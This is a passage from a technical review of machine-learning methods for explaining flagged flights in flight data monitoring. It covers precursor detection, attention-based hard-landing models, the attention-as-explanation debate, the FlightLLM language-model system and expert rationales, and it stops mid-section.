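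An autoencoder's error, broken down by second, shows when a flight was most unusual, which may not be when it began to go wrong. On the imaginary flight, the error might well peak during the steep descent, although the sequence began earlier, when the aircraft stayed high. Finding the start of a sequence requires information about the event it led to. Researchers have therefore trained models on flights labelled with one particular event, such as a fast approach or a hard landing, and used the models to search for precursors to that event.

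### Learning about moments from a label on the whole flight

An exceedance system records that a flight was too fast at 1,000 feet, but nobody has marked the point at which it started to go wrong. Janakiraman (2017), in *Explaining Aviation Safety Incidents Using Deep Temporal Multiple Instance Learning*, addressed this with a technique for data in which groups are labeled but their members are not. Each group is called a bag, and its members are called instances. A bag is positive if at least one of its instances is positive; otherwise it is negative. Here the bag is a flight, and each instance is everything recorded up to a given point on the approach.

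The software moves along the approach in steps of a quarter of a nautical mile. A gated recurrent unit, which is a neural network with a memory, keeps a running summary h of the flight so far and updates it at each step:

h_new = (1 − z) × h_old + z × h̃

Here h̃ is a candidate summary that includes the latest readings, and z, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old summary to replace. If z stays at 0.1, 35% of a summary from ten steps ago (2.5 miles) remains, compared with practically nothing if z stays at 0.9. The network has 20 such units and learns when each should update, so some can keep information about an early event while others follow the latest readings.

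Further layers turn the summary into a probability for each step. The flight's own probability, ŷ, is simply the highest of these. Training compares it with the flight's label y, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

loss = −[y ln ŷ + (1 − y) ln(1 − ŷ)]

Suppose the step probabilities are 0.02 at 15 miles from the runway, 0.60 at 9 miles, 0.30 at 6 miles and 0.95 at 4 miles, so ŷ, the highest of them, is 0.95. If the flight really was too fast, the loss is 0.05 and the network barely changes. If the flight was normal, the loss is 3.0, and training lowers the 0.95, then the 0.60, until the probability is low at every step. Over many flights, high probabilities tend to remain only at moments that are common on fast flights and rare on normal ones. An analyst can read a rise in the probability as a candidate precursor and a fall as a sign that the crew corrected something.

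But the loss on the fast flight would have been the same if the probability at 9 miles had been 0.02, because one step with a high probability is enough, and high probabilities are easiest to reach close to the event. Training also pushes down the probability of problems that crews usually correct, since those problems appear on many normal flights too. So even when the model is right about a flight, the first rise in probability is better read as the latest point by which the trouble had started than as the start itself.

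### Results on about 500 fast approaches

Janakiraman used recordings from one airline's Airbus A319s and A320s in Europe between April 2010 and October 2011. A flight had the event if its airspeed stayed above the target plus a tolerance for a nautical mile on either side of the 1,000-foot point, which excluded gusts and noisy readings. About 500 flights met this definition. Each record began about 25 nautical miles from the runway and had about 100 steps.

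Janakiraman kept about 60 of the more than 300 recorded parameters. The inputs for the tests excluded airspeed and parameters that closely follow it, such as groundspeed. Otherwise, the network could have identified high speed as a precursor of high speed.

The table shows each model's area under the curve (AUC) on test flights. AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen fast flight higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

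| Model | Test AUC |
|---|---|
| Full model | 0.984 |
| Without the fully connected layer after the memory | 0.979 |
| Without the memory | 0.945 |
| Support vector machine for bags, with past steps added | 0.880 |
| ADOPT, an earlier NASA method for finding precursors | 0.828 |
| Support vector machine for bags | 0.798 |

Janakiraman acknowledges that ADOPT's low score is not a fair measure of the method, because it was not designed to classify whole flights. The network did better with memory but still did well without it, so most fast flights must be recognisable from single moments.

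The AUC is also a score for whole flights. A network could have a high AUC while marking the wrong moments, because nobody had labelled the right ones. The records run to touchdown, about 3 miles past the 1,000-foot check, so the network had data from the event itself. The result is therefore about recognising fast approaches after they happen, which suits FDM but is easier than forecasting them.

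The evidence on timing comes from plots of the step probabilities. For nearly all test flights, the probability began close to zero. On the fast flights it climbed towards 1 as the aircraft neared 1,000 feet, while on most normal flights it stayed low.

On one fast flight, most parameters were normal at 25 miles. At 13 miles and about 2,500 feet, as the aircraft turned to line up with the runway, the speed reference was unusually high, which Janakiraman attributes to an incorrect setting. The engines ran faster, the aircraft sped up and the model's probability rose. About 8 miles out, the speed reference, airspeed and probability all fell. From about 1,500 feet, the probability rose again because the crew was late in extending the flaps, which add drag. The aircraft was still too fast at 1,000 feet. An exceedance report would contain only that last fact, while the model also shows the analyst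 when the probability rose earlier in the approach.

The model also gave a high probability to a normal flight that had begun in a similar way. The flight's speed reference and engine speed were high at 10 miles and about 4,000 feet, then returned to normal after the crew engaged the autopilot. Because the flight was labeled normal, this counts as a false positive, but a safety team might learn more from it than from many true positives because the crew recovered.

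### A score for every parameter at every step

The probability at each time step shows when a flight began to go wrong, but not which parameters were involved. To find them, NASA's software alters the parameters one at a time during the high-probability period and measures which change lowers the probability most. Bleu Laine, Puranik and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Class Multiple Instance Learning for Predicting Precursors to Aviation Safety Events*, point out that this can miss interactions between parameters. For example, the method would have trouble identifying a mismatch between two engines' fan speeds if each speed was ordinary on its own.

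Their alternative gives each parameter its own small network, which produces a score between 0 and 1 at every step. A recurrent unit then combines the scores into a probability for each step, and the highest probability again becomes the flight's. The analyst can read the time from the probabilities and the parameters from the scores, without a second procedure.

Bleu Laine and colleagues tested this on public recordings of one type of regional jet, using 58 parameters over the 20 nautical miles before the aircraft reached 1,000 feet. On the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that were right with the share of events caught, their model scored 0.90 for high-speed approaches and the NASA model scored 0.88. For steep approaches, the scores were 0.83 and 0.70. The new model had an advantage in this comparison because the researchers tried 36 combinations of settings for it but ran NASA's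 on its defaults.

Altitude had the highest parameter score for high-speed approaches, and radio altitude, the height above the ground, had the highest for steep ones. Bleu Laine and colleagues expected altitude to rank high because it is part of the definition of both events. A high score for altitude might mean that the aircraft had too much height to lose, or only that the network had learned to recognise when the aircraft was nearing 1,000 feet. An analyst would have to check the altitude chart to tell which.

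The ranking also discards information. Bleu Laine and colleagues describe a raw score as the probability that a parameter is a precursor, but they rank parameters by how far the score is from 0.5. Scores of 0.8 and 0.2 therefore rank equally, although 0.2 should mean that the parameter is probably not a precursor.

On one high-speed flight, the step probability crossed the threshold only about 1.5 nautical miles before the 1,000-foot point, which is less than 40 seconds at 140 knots. The flight may have begun to go wrong earlier, with the highlighted period showing only when the evidence became conclusive.

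Bleu Laine and colleagues had no expert available, so they checked their parameter scores against those of the NASA method, which experts had validated for a few events. They call this second-hand validation. The two methods agreed fairly well, but both learn from flight-level labels and take the maximum over time, so they could make the same mistakes. The team also used agreement with the NASA scores as one of the measures for choosing among versions of their model.

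### What hard-landing models highlight

The sequence of events that matters in a hard landing may last only seconds. Several neural networks predict hard landings and highlight parts of the flight recording, mostly using attention.

Attention is a way of averaging. The network produces a summary hₜ of each moment t and a score sₜ, and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

αₜ = exp(sₜ) / Σ exp(sₖ)

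The network then makes its prediction from the weighted average, Σ αₜhₜ. If the scores at 8, 5 and 2 seconds before touchdown are 1, 2 and 4, the weights are 4%, 11% and 84%. Software can draw the weights as a coloured strip under the flight's charts, with the moment 2 seconds before touchdown brightest. Because the weights add up to 1, an ordinary landing gets a bright moment too, unless the network spreads its weights evenly.

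SDTAN, which Chen, Shang and colleagues published in 2023, applies attention to time intervals, and its other components relate parameters to each other and select among them. It highlights intervals and parameters with large weights. *A Dual Two-Stage Attention-based Model for interpretable hard landing prediction* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes SDTAN's successor, DUTSAM, which has two parallel modules. One encodes the data by time and the other by parameter, and the two apply attention in opposite orders. DUTSAM's output highlights both moments and parameters, and on 37,920 flights it predicted hard landings better than the comparison models.

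IMTCN uses a class activation map, a method from image recognition. Li, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *IMTCN*, gave parameters with different sampling rates separate convolutional networks, whose filters respond to short patterns in the recording. In the basic form of the method, the score for "hard landing" is the average over time of

M(t) = Σ wₖ fₖ(t)

where fₖ(t) is how strongly filter k responds at time t and wₖ is the filter's weight. Suppose one filter responds to a sudden pull on the controls and has a weight of 2, and another responds to a steady descent and has a weight of −1. If their responses three seconds before touchdown are 0.9 and 0.2, that moment adds 2 × 0.9 − 1 × 0.2 = 1.6 to the total. Unlike an attention weight, M(t) has a sign, so the analyst can tell whether a moment counted for or against a hard landing. Each response also draws on the readings just before it, so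 the brightest second may reflect something slightly earlier.

Li and colleagues trained and tested IMTCN on 37,943 A320 flights, on which it recognised exceedances and predicted them 2 and 4 seconds ahead. They judged its highlights through case studies, as Shang and colleagues did for DUTSAM. A case study can show that a highlight makes sense on one flight, but not how often a highlight would mislead an analyst. A reader who already knows the landing was hard will also find most highlights near the flare reasonable.

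Shang co-authored all three models and *Can Large Language Models Explain Flight Safety Events?*, the 2026 paper that tests a language-model system against SDTAN and IMTCN. The paper acknowledges that researchers still have to analyze attention weights after the fact to interpret them, and that domain experts have to translate the highlights into causes. It describes SDTAN's explanation as a display of attention weights, which leaves the same work to the reader.

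The 2026 paper also retrained both models on a smaller dataset of 704 flights, 282 of them hard landings. SDTAN classified 80% of the test flights correctly and IMTCN 66%, while calling every landing normal would have been right about 60% of the time. The paper attributes IMTCN's result to the small dataset, which is plausible because IMTCN has many separate networks to train. An airline with only a few hundred labelled landings should check a model's accuracy before looking at its highlights, because highlights explain very little if the model is barely better than guessing. The recordings began 30 seconds before touchdown, so neither model could have highlighted anything earlier.

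Time may be the wrong axis. *CCAN* (2025) argues that hard-landing models give too much weight to patterns in time and too little to how a landing develops with altitude. If only one of two aircraft floats above the runway for several seconds, they will be at different heights five seconds before touchdown, so the same control input at that moment will mean something different for each.

*An interpretable precursor-driven hierarchical model for predictive aircraft safety* (2024) presents a model that predicts unstable approaches. The model first builds a sequence of events from switches and modes, then uses that sequence to guide its search of the continuous parameters. Starting with the crew's switch and mode selections is appealing because the reviewers in Das and colleagues' study also reconstructed flights that way. The paper goes beyond case studies by evaluating the interpretations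 quantitatively and analyzing cases the model got wrong.

### Do attention weights explain a prediction?

Computer scientists have argued since 2019 about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions, mostly for models that classify text. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reported that attention weights often did not correlate with importance measured by gradients, and that very different weights could lead to equivalent predictions.

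To illustrate the second problem, suppose an aircraft sinks too fast from 8 to 3 seconds before touchdown. The network's summary of each of those moments includes the fast descent, so the network can put most of its weight on any of them and still predict a hard landing. An analyst might blame the approach if the weight is at 8 seconds, or the flare if it is at 3 seconds.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the answer depends on what one means by an explanation, and that a fair test has to involve the whole model. They proposed four tests:

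- Replace the learned weights with equal ones. If the predictions are no worse, the weights were not doing much.
- Train the model several times from different random starts to see how much the weights vary anyway.
- Freeze the weights and use them in a simpler model, to see whether they carry useful information on their own.
- Train a complete rival model to make the same predictions with different weights, instead of altering the weights of a finished one.

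The rival weights did poorly when used in a simpler model. The learned weights had therefore captured something the rivals had not, even though both gave similar predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the earlier work had not shown that attention is useless for explanation, which is a much weaker claim than that attention explains predictions.

Another objection is that better tools exist. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argues that anyone who wants faithful importance scores should use methods designed to produce them, such as LIME and integrated gradients, instead of attention. The argument is strong for an FDM team, which has few enough flags that the extra computing time is manageable, though the scores from these methods also depend on choices such as the baseline.

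*A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) urges great care with attention but says it can still help find faults. If a hard-landing model gives most of its weight to readings from after touchdown, its developers know that something is wrong. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, considered only tasks where attention correlated well with importance. After experiments on people's trust and reliance, they still concluded that attention could not serve as an explanation.

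Recent work on time series uses data closer to flight data. Akamatsu and Yamanaka (2026), in *When Attention Does Not Explain the Peak*, studied a network that forecasts Panama's electricity demand for the next 24 hours. The network gives each of those hours an attention weight based on its weather and calendar data. Over 31 days, the hour with the largest weight was never the hour of peak demand, and its median error was 5 hours, even though the forecast itself put the peak in exactly the right hour 52% of the time, with a median error of zero.

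The attention weights followed a similar pattern from day to day, and they became nearly equal when Akamatsu and Yamanaka replaced the weather data with averages. An analyst could easily assume that a pattern this stable and responsive to the data was meaningful. But when the researchers trained the model from three random starts, the median error of the attention peak ranged from 1 to 6 hours, while the forecast's median error stayed at zero. A retrained hard-landing model might likewise highlight a different moment without changing its predictions.

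The comparison with electricity demand has limits. The attention covered future weather, not past demand, and Akamatsu and Yamanaka suggest that it may help the network combine weather data without being meant to find the peak. Electricity demand also has a strong daily cycle, whereas *Fine-Grained Time and Hidden Feature Learning for Interpretable Hard Landing Prediction* (2025) notes that quick access recorder data have little periodicity.

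*Why Attention Fails* (2025) tested a forecasting network on artificial data in which each event depended on the one before. The network failed to attend to the segments where events occurred. Flights contain many such events, including mode changes and flap selections, so this failure may be the more relevant one for FDM.

The best recent evidence in favour of attention concerns variables rather than moments. *CVTA* (2026) describes a network that forecasts measurements such as those of hospital patients. Masking the three variables with the most attention raised the mean squared error by 0.042, while masking the three with the least changed it by about 0.00001. The network's forecasts clearly depended on the variables it weighted heavily. The test does not show whether the first of those variables mattered more than the third, which an analyst who looks only at the variable with the most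 attention would need to know.

These results suggest that attention can be informative in some models and misleading in others, so an airline should ask for a test on the model it is buying. Step probabilities like Janakiraman's avoid part of the dispute because the highest one is the flight's score, whereas an attention weight may not have influenced the score. But each probability depends on everything recorded up to that step, so a high value 4 miles out could be due to something that happened 9 miles out.

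### From a moment to a mechanism

Even a highlight that correctly shows what a model used shows only an association. Janakiraman defines a precursor as a correlated event that comes before the incident. The parameters were selected partly using Granger causality, which, despite its name, tests whether past values of one series help predict another.

Late flaps are strongly associated with fast approaches, yet most crews who set their flaps late may still arrive at a normal speed. Prompted by the precursors, Janakiraman compared the flights and found that one nautical mile before the 1,000-foot point, about 85% of normal flights had their final flap setting, but only 12% of fast flights did. If 20 of every 1,000 approaches were fast, about 18 of those would have late flaps, but so would 147 of the 980 normal ones.

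It is also unclear whether the late flaps or the high speed came first. Late flaps mean less drag, which keeps the speed up. But aircraft have a maximum speed for extending flaps, so a crew that is already too fast may have to wait. On one fast flight, the speed reference and engine speed were high at 10 miles, and the airspeed stayed high even after both came down. Janakiraman thinks the earlier high speed may have delayed the flaps. On a normal flight that the model wrongly flagged, the flaps were late but the speed never rose.

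An airline that thought late flaps were the cause would remind crews to select them sooner. If the cause was actually the speed reference, that reminder would do little, and the airline should instead look at how crews set the reference during the turn towards the runway. A flight operations expert can decide between the two explanations by comparing the speed with the flap limits and checking the order of the crew's selections.

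*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) argues that scoring inputs separately cannot faithfully explain how a time-series model behaves overall, because the scores leave out the structure that connects the inputs over time. It calls for explanations as graphs, but describes building a method that meets its criteria as an open problem. Such a graph might show that a model links a high speed reference to late flaps, and late flaps to a fast approach. The graph would describe only the model, so an expert would still have to decide whether aircraft and crews work that way.

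The recording also limits how far back a highlight can go. On the imaginary flight, the earliest moment these models could mark is when the aircraft failed to start descending as usual, because the controller's earlier instruction is not in the data.

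## Can a language model explain a flagged flight in words?

An expert has to turn rankings and highlights into a sentence such as "the flare came late". A large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, can write that sentence itself. *Can Large Language Models Explain Flight Safety Events?* presents FlightLLM, which classifies Airbus A320 landings as hard or normal and gives reasons in plain words.

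The study counts a landing as hard if vertical acceleration reaches 1.5 g at touchdown. Airbus' *Hard Landing, a Case Study for Crews and Maintenance Personnel* describes a touchdown at 2.74 g, so many of the study's hard landings may have been firm rather than damaging.

### From the recording to the prompt

Language models handle long tables of numbers badly, partly because they split each number into pieces before processing it. FlightLLM therefore takes 32 parameters from the last 30 seconds before touchdown, at four values per second, and reduces these nearly 4,000 numbers to about 40 features for the model.

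Some features are general statistics that a programming library calculates automatically, such as the variance of changes in vertical speed. A few have no obvious physical meaning. The researchers used aviation knowledge to design the rest, including the time from 20 feet to touchdown, the fastest pitch change and the strongest crosswind.

The recording stops when all the landing gear is on the ground, which is meant to exclude signals from after touchdown. But the nosewheel normally touches down after the main wheels, so the last readings may include the impact. None of the features uses vertical acceleration, but an impact also changes pitch and vertical speed.

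Next, the software gives each feature one of five labels, based on percentiles like those behind the bands on an analyst's chart.

| Label | Where the value falls | Share of flights |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely low | Up to the 5th percentile | 5% |
| Slightly low | 5th to 25th | 20% |
| Normal | 25th to 75th | 50% |
| Slightly high | 75th to 95th | 20% |
| Extremely high | 95th and above | 5% |

The prompt contains the label, the raw value and a description of the feature. The label is there because a language model can infer little from a vertical speed of −800 feet per minute without some indication of what is usual. As with percentile bands, though, an ordinary flight has some unusual values by chance. With 40 features, it gets an average of four "extreme" labels and 16 "slight" ones.

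CatBoost, the decision-tree model used in the Doha study, then predicts from the same features whether the landing was hard. Its prediction and probability go into the prompt as a hint, which the language model may reject.

The prompt also includes two past landings, the most similar normal one and the most similar hard one. FlightLLM measures the similarity of two lists of features, x and d, by their cosine:

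similarity = Σ xᵢdᵢ / (√Σ xᵢ² × √Σ dᵢ²)

This works only if the features are on a common scale. One feature, the average squared airspeed, has values around 16,000, while another, the fastest pitch change, is around 3 degrees per second. In raw units, airspeed would largely determine which landings counted as similar.

The prompt tells the language model to act as an expert in flight data, reason step by step, use only the features provided and avoid speculation. It also tells the model to relate unusual features to what the pilot did, which conflicts with avoiding speculation whenever the features don't show why the aircraft moved as it did. The output has a classification, a list of reasons with importance scores, and a counterfactual, which describes what would have had to be different for the landing to count as normal.

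### Accuracy on the test flights

The researchers found 282 hard landings among 37,929 flights and added 422 randomly chosen normal landings. The percentages they report correspond to a test set of 141 flights, 56 hard and 85 normal. They tried FlightLLM with GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V1 and GLM-4.7-flash. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, so a current, much stronger model might do better.

| System | Accuracy | Hard landings caught (of 56) | Normal landings flagged (of 85) |
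|---|---|---|---|
| FlightLLM with DeepSeek | 81.56% | 36 | 6 |
| FlightLLM with GPT-3.5 | 81.56% | 38 | 8 |
| FlightLLM with GLM | 78.01% | 42 | 17 |
| SDTAN | 80.14% | 44 | 16 |
| Convolutional network | 77.30% | 47 | 23 |
| IMTCN | 65.96% | 38 | 30 |
| DeepSeek version without the five labels | 76.60% | 45 | 22 |
| DeepSeek version without the CatBoost hint | 75.18% | 31 | 10 |
| DeepSeek version without the two examples | 73.76% | 46 | 27 |

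The DeepSeek version had the highest precision, 85.71% (36 of its 42 flags were right), but its recall was low: it caught only 64.29% of the hard landings. It classified only two more flights correctly than SDTAN did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The four older methods are weak baselines because they were only 55% to 58% accurate, and calling every landing normal would be 60% accurate.

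Removing the labels or the examples raised recall but roughly quadrupled the false alarms. The researchers suggest that the language model treats large raw numbers as abnormal, and that without similar landings for comparison it treats minor fluctuations as decisive. But the labels may also lead the model to dismiss a dangerous value, because a value just below the 95th percentile is labelled only "slightly high".

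Without the CatBoost hint, the system caught fewer hard landings and raised more false alarms. The paper doesn't report how well CatBoost does alone. If CatBoost gets 115 or more of the 141 flights right, as FlightLLM did, the language model adds nothing to the classification. Its reasons might then sound plausible without describing how CatBoost classified the flight.

### What happens when hard landings are rare

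Hard landings made up 40% of the study's sample but only 0.74% of the original flights. This changes what a flag is worth. If p is the share of landings that are hard,

precision = recall × p / [recall × p + false-alarm rate × (1 − p)]

Six false alarms among 85 normal landings is a rate of about 7%. At the same rates, the DeepSeek version would catch about 181 of the 282 hard landings in the full set of 37,929 flights and flag about 2,660 normal ones. About 6% of its 2,840 flags would be hard landings, so an analyst would have to open about 16 flagged flights to find one.

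The other 15 would come with equally fluent explanations. Each would include real values and correct percentile labels, because an ordinary landing also has a few extreme features. An analyst could not spot the false alarms by looking for badly written or unsupported text.

The 6% is rough because it is based on six false alarms. The true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as low as 3%, which would make about 14% of flags real, or as high as 15%, which would make about 3% real. For half the flags to be real, FlightLLM would have to wrongly flag no more than about one in 200 normal landings, and a test with 85 normal landings is too small to measure a rate that low.

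An FDM programme can avoid this problem for hard landings. The recorder stores vertical acceleration, so a simple exceedance rule will find every landing above 1.5 g, and the airline can use the language model only to explain those landings. The prompt would have to state that the landing was hard, since FlightLLM otherwise classified 20 of the 56 hard landings as normal. No such rule exists for flights that an autoencoder flags as generally unusual, so the analyst would still face mostly false alarms there.

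### What the data show about one landing

The paper prints one explanation in full, for a hard landing that FlightLLM classified correctly. In paraphrase, it gives six reasons.

| Value from the recording | How unusual it was | What the generated text adds |
|---|---|---|
| 2.25 seconds from 20 feet to touchdown | Extremely short | The pilot may have flared late or not at all |
| Pitch changed by up to 2.8 degrees per second | Top 25% | The pilot was trying to raise the nose quickly to slow the descent |
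| Pitch command changed very fast | Top 5% | The pilot probably made an emergency pull on the stick |
| Vertical speed varied widely | Top 5% | The pilot may have kept pushing and pulling to stay on the glide slope |
| Crosswind reached 12 knots | Top 25% | Wind may have made the flare harder |
| Low average squared airspeed from 20 to 5 feet | Bottom 5% | Speed control may have been poor, or the wind may have reduced the speed |

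The values in the left column come from the recording, and anyone with the data can check them. The right column mixes physical reasoning with guesses about what the pilot was trying to do.

The aircraft took 2.25 seconds to descend the last 20 feet, an average of 533 feet per minute. At the recorded speed, it would have taken about 1.8 seconds on a 3-degree path without a flare, so the flare was more likely late or weak than absent. But a short time from 20 feet means little more than a fast descent, which is what makes a landing hard, so this reason describes the event more than it explains it.

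The recorder stores both pilots' pitch inputs, so software can establish that a stick moved sharply, but not that the pilot felt there was an emergency. The pilot might have been responding to a gust, or an instructor might have stepped in. SmartCockpit's *Airbus A320 Hard Landing* summarises an accident in which a co-pilot still in line training flared late. None of FlightLLM's inputs would reveal that the co-pilot was in training. Its features include only one pitch command, so its text can't identify which pilot moved the stick.

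Even a late flare may have started with something other than the pilot, such as the wind. Airbus' *A Focus on the Landing Flare* describes an A320 whose airspeed fell below the approach speed at 200 feet because the tailwind varied. BEA's *Approach with strong turbulent lateral wind, destabilization below 200 ft* (2017), a French accident report, describes an Air France A319 that landed hard in Paris in 2011 after a late flare in a strong, turbulent crosswind. FlightLLM's wind features cover only the last 50 feet, so they would miss a gust at 200 feet, although the gust's effects on speed and pitch might remain.

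The researchers count it as a strength that FlightLLM gave more weight to the pilot's actions than to wind. That weighting may be right for this landing, but a system with so little information about wind will tend to reach the same conclusion about other landings.

The airspeed reason gives a squared speed of 16,011, which a pilot would find much easier to judge as about 126.5 knots. An aircraft approaches more slowly when it is light, so a low speed doesn't necessarily mean poor control. The researchers also read the chart as showing the airspeed dipping briefly and then returning to near the normal average, which is hard to reconcile with a value in the bottom 5%. The generated text rightly adds that low speed alone does not necessarily cause a hard landing.

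An "emergency pull" would suggest a need for training, while a gust might call for better wind information. When the recorder trace doesn't make the reason clear, the FDM manager may contact the pilots, according to ARGUS's *FOQA Research Brief 2025* (2025).

A better system could turn its guesses into questions that the gatekeeper could ask the crew without suggesting an answer. For example, "The pilot made an emergency pull" would become "The stick moved sharply just before touchdown. What were you responding to?"

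### Would a longer flare have changed the result?

A good counterfactual is the smallest change to the input that changes the model's answer. For a landing x and a classifier f, that change gives the closest x′ for which f(x′) ≠ f(x). This can be more useful than a list of reasons because it indicates how far the flight was from the boundary between hard and normal landings.

According to FlightLLM's counterfactual, the landing might have counted as normal if the last 20 feet had taken more than 3.5 seconds, the average descent from 50 feet had been slower than 400 feet per minute, and the fastest pitch change had been below 2 degrees per second. The conclusion in the text is that the pilot should flare earlier and hold a consistent pitch.

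The researchers do not report rerunning FlightLLM with these values to see whether the answer changed. The test is simple, but CatBoost must be rerun too, because leaving its old prediction in the prompt would still indicate that the landing was hard. It would also be worth testing each change separately, since one might have been enough.

Even if the answer changed, that would only show how the software behaves. A pilot can't directly choose how long the last 20 feet take. Raising the nose slows the descent, so a slower pitch change with everything else the same might have caused a harder landing. An extra 1.25 seconds at about 126 knots also uses another 80 metres of runway. "Flare earlier" is sensible advice for a late flare, but it comes more from general flying knowledge than from the three thresholds.

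Language models have a poor record on this task. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on simple tables of features, which resemble FlightLLM's input. The models predicted, for example, whether a house would cost more than $1.5 million based on its area and number of floors, bedrooms and bathrooms. They then had to change the features so that their prediction would change, and the researchers checked in a new conversation whether it did.

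With no further instructions, the models nearly always changed the prediction, but they altered the features much more than necessary. When OpenAI's o3 had to turn a cheaper house into an expensive one, it set every feature to its largest possible value 46% of the time. When Mayne and colleagues asked for the smallest change, the models usually changed too little to alter the prediction. On an income task, the share of counterfactuals that changed the prediction fell from 97% to 36%.

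Either mistake could mislead a flight operations expert. A change that is too large makes a marginal landing look much worse than it was. If the change is too small, the expert may believe that another half second would have been enough when the model would still have classified the landing as hard. FlightLLM doesn't require the smallest change, so its changes are more likely to be too large than too small.

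Larger models may help. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to edit short texts so that the same model would classify them differently. The share of edits that worked rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. But Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between a model's general ability and its performance, perhaps because they also required the change to be as small as possible.

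Kalyvas and colleagues also had the models identify their main reasons before making the edit. The edits became smaller and more like the reasons people gave, but they changed the answer less often. FlightLLM also outputs its reasons before the counterfactual, so a convincing match between the two is weak evidence that either reflects how the system made its decision.

### How the researchers judged the explanations

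The main evidence is a comparison of the model's printed explanation with charts of the same landing. The charts show that vertical speed and pitch changed sharply at the end, later than on 95% of normal flights, and that the pitch command swung back and forth. The researchers concluded that the pilot flared late and corrected abruptly, which matches the model's explanation.

This is evidence for the late flare on one landing, but the researchers already knew the outcome, as in the case studies of hard-landing highlights. An explanation of one of the six false alarms would have been more informative because it would have shown what explanation the system produces when it is wrong.

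The researchers also compared how the three language models weighted the features. All three gave the most weight to vertical speed, pitch and timing. GLM gave airspeed more weight than the others did, and GPT-3.5 spread its weights more widely. Agreement on the main factors is reassuring but not surprising, since the models received the same features and descriptions, and nearly half the features concerned pitch or vertical speed.

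No analysts or pilots took part in a trial. The paper calls the system's interpretability "unprecedented", but nobody measured whether its text helped anyone understand a landing faster or more accurately.

### Language models on other recordings

FlightLLM's developers had good reason not to rely on a language model alone. *Detect, Explain, Interpret* (Stanzione, Barbe and colleagues, 2026) tested five general-purpose models on recordings from a data-storage system. Each recording had 171 channels and lasted about 18 hours. Engineers had deliberately caused faults in some of the recordings, so the right answers were known.

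Most of the models reported an anomaly in every recording, including the normal ones. On average, they named a correct channel only 1% to 2% of the time. Telling them that there was a fault and which components it affected improved their estimates of its timing by 14 percentage points and of its type by 5, but did not improve their judgement of its severity. An airline might therefore use other software to find the anomaly and the parameters involved, use the language model to put the finding into words, and have an expert judge its severity.

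*Evaluating Large Language Models for Time Series Anomaly Detection in Aerospace Software* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results on simulated spacecraft data. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 were right about roughly 70% of time windows when they predicted a single signal and looked for large prediction errors. With several signals, their accuracy ranged from 41% to 57%, about the same as guessing. They often mistook normal fluctuations in one signal for a fault, which is a serious weakness for flight data with dozens of parameters.

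Liu and colleagues also tried Qwen3 on a real gyroscope failure from 2022. It detected the failure promptly but had raised two false alarms beforehand. Adding an example of normal data to the prompt removed both, but adding a similar stretch of past data produced a longer one. FlightLLM gained more from similar landings, possibly because it gives the model one of each kind to compare.

*AXIS* (Lan, Le and colleagues, 2025) starts after another system has found the anomaly. A separate neural network reads the whole series, and AXIS passes its summary to the language model together with the numbers from the suspicious interval. This lets the model compare a dip with what came before. AXIS scored 3.02 on open-ended questions, compared with 2.86 for the best alternative. But it handles only one series at a time, and the researchers tested it on artificial data, with reference answers written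 by language models. A good score on this test means that AXIS describes shapes well, such as a sudden drop, but is little evidence that it can explain what caused them in an aircraft.

The usual ways of scoring generated text can also miss dangerous errors. *AIS-LLM* (2025), which covers unusual ship movements, evaluates explanations by their similarity to reference texts. A score based on word overlap would barely distinguish "the flare began late" from "the flare began early", although they call for opposite advice.

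Checking the text against charts is more practical. *LLM-Agents Driven Automated Simulation Testing and Analysis of small Uncrewed Aerial Systems* (2025) describes software that selects parameters from a drone's flight log and plots them. A language model that can read images then writes a report from the plots, and an analyst can check the text against the same plots.

### Attaching the evidence to each statement

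*GURU* describes a system that separates language from evidence more strictly. Its language models help people state what they want and review evidence, but make no consequential decisions. Specialised models propose answers, a rules engine checks them against fixed limits, and established physical models confirm them. A reviewer can inspect the data, the rules engine's decisions and the calculations without relying on a language model's account of its own reasoning.

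The evidence trails in GURU's airspace tool serve the same purpose. The paper's example is explicitly a candidate for review, not a finding that anyone broke a rule. A trail for the hard landing could link "the flare came late" to the pitch curve, the time and the reference set. It could link "emergency pull" only to the stick movement, so the analyst could see that nothing in the recording supports the word "emergency".

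Such a trail would make individual statements easier to check, but it would not show whether the classification was stable. GURU's satellite-tracking tool repeats each detection about 30 times with small changes that imitate measurement error, then shows the operator how often the answer changed. FlightLLM could do the same. Its data have four readings per second, so the 2.25 seconds from 20 feet could easily be 2 or 2.5. If that difference changed the classification from a hard landing to a normal one, or the main reason from a late flare to a gust, the analyst should know before calling the crew.

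## What is gained when experts explain their verdicts to the software?

Experts can also explain their decisions to the software. An expert who dismisses a flagged flight usually has a reason, and unless someone passes that reason on to the detector, next month's list is likely to contain more flights of the same kind.

Sharma, Das and colleagues (2016), in *Active Learning with Rationales for Identifying Operationally Significant Anomalies in Aviation*, tested a way for experts to explain their verdicts to software, using arrivals at Denver. Experts give a verdict on each flagged flight and a reason for it, called a rationale. The researchers then turn the rationale into a new feature that a computer can calculate for every flight.

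The data came from air traffic control radar, not flight recorders. The software had each aircraft's position, altitude, distance from other traffic and details of its turn towards the runway, but no flap settings, engine power or autopilot modes. Sharma and colleagues intended the tool for controllers who review airspace safety. An FDM analyst could use the same method, but the results may not carry over.

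### Three reasons behind 26 verdicts

MKAD flagged 153 of about 2,400 arrivals in August 2014. Two experts reviewed the flagged flights and judged 26 operationally significant. The review took about 33 hours, or 13 minutes per flight, spread over several weeks because the experts had little time.

Sharma and colleagues write that fewer than 1% of statistical anomalies usually turn out to matter, but the share here was 17%. That share presumably depends on how far down the ranked list the experts go and what they count as a safety concern.

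One or more of three reasons explained most of the 26 verdicts.

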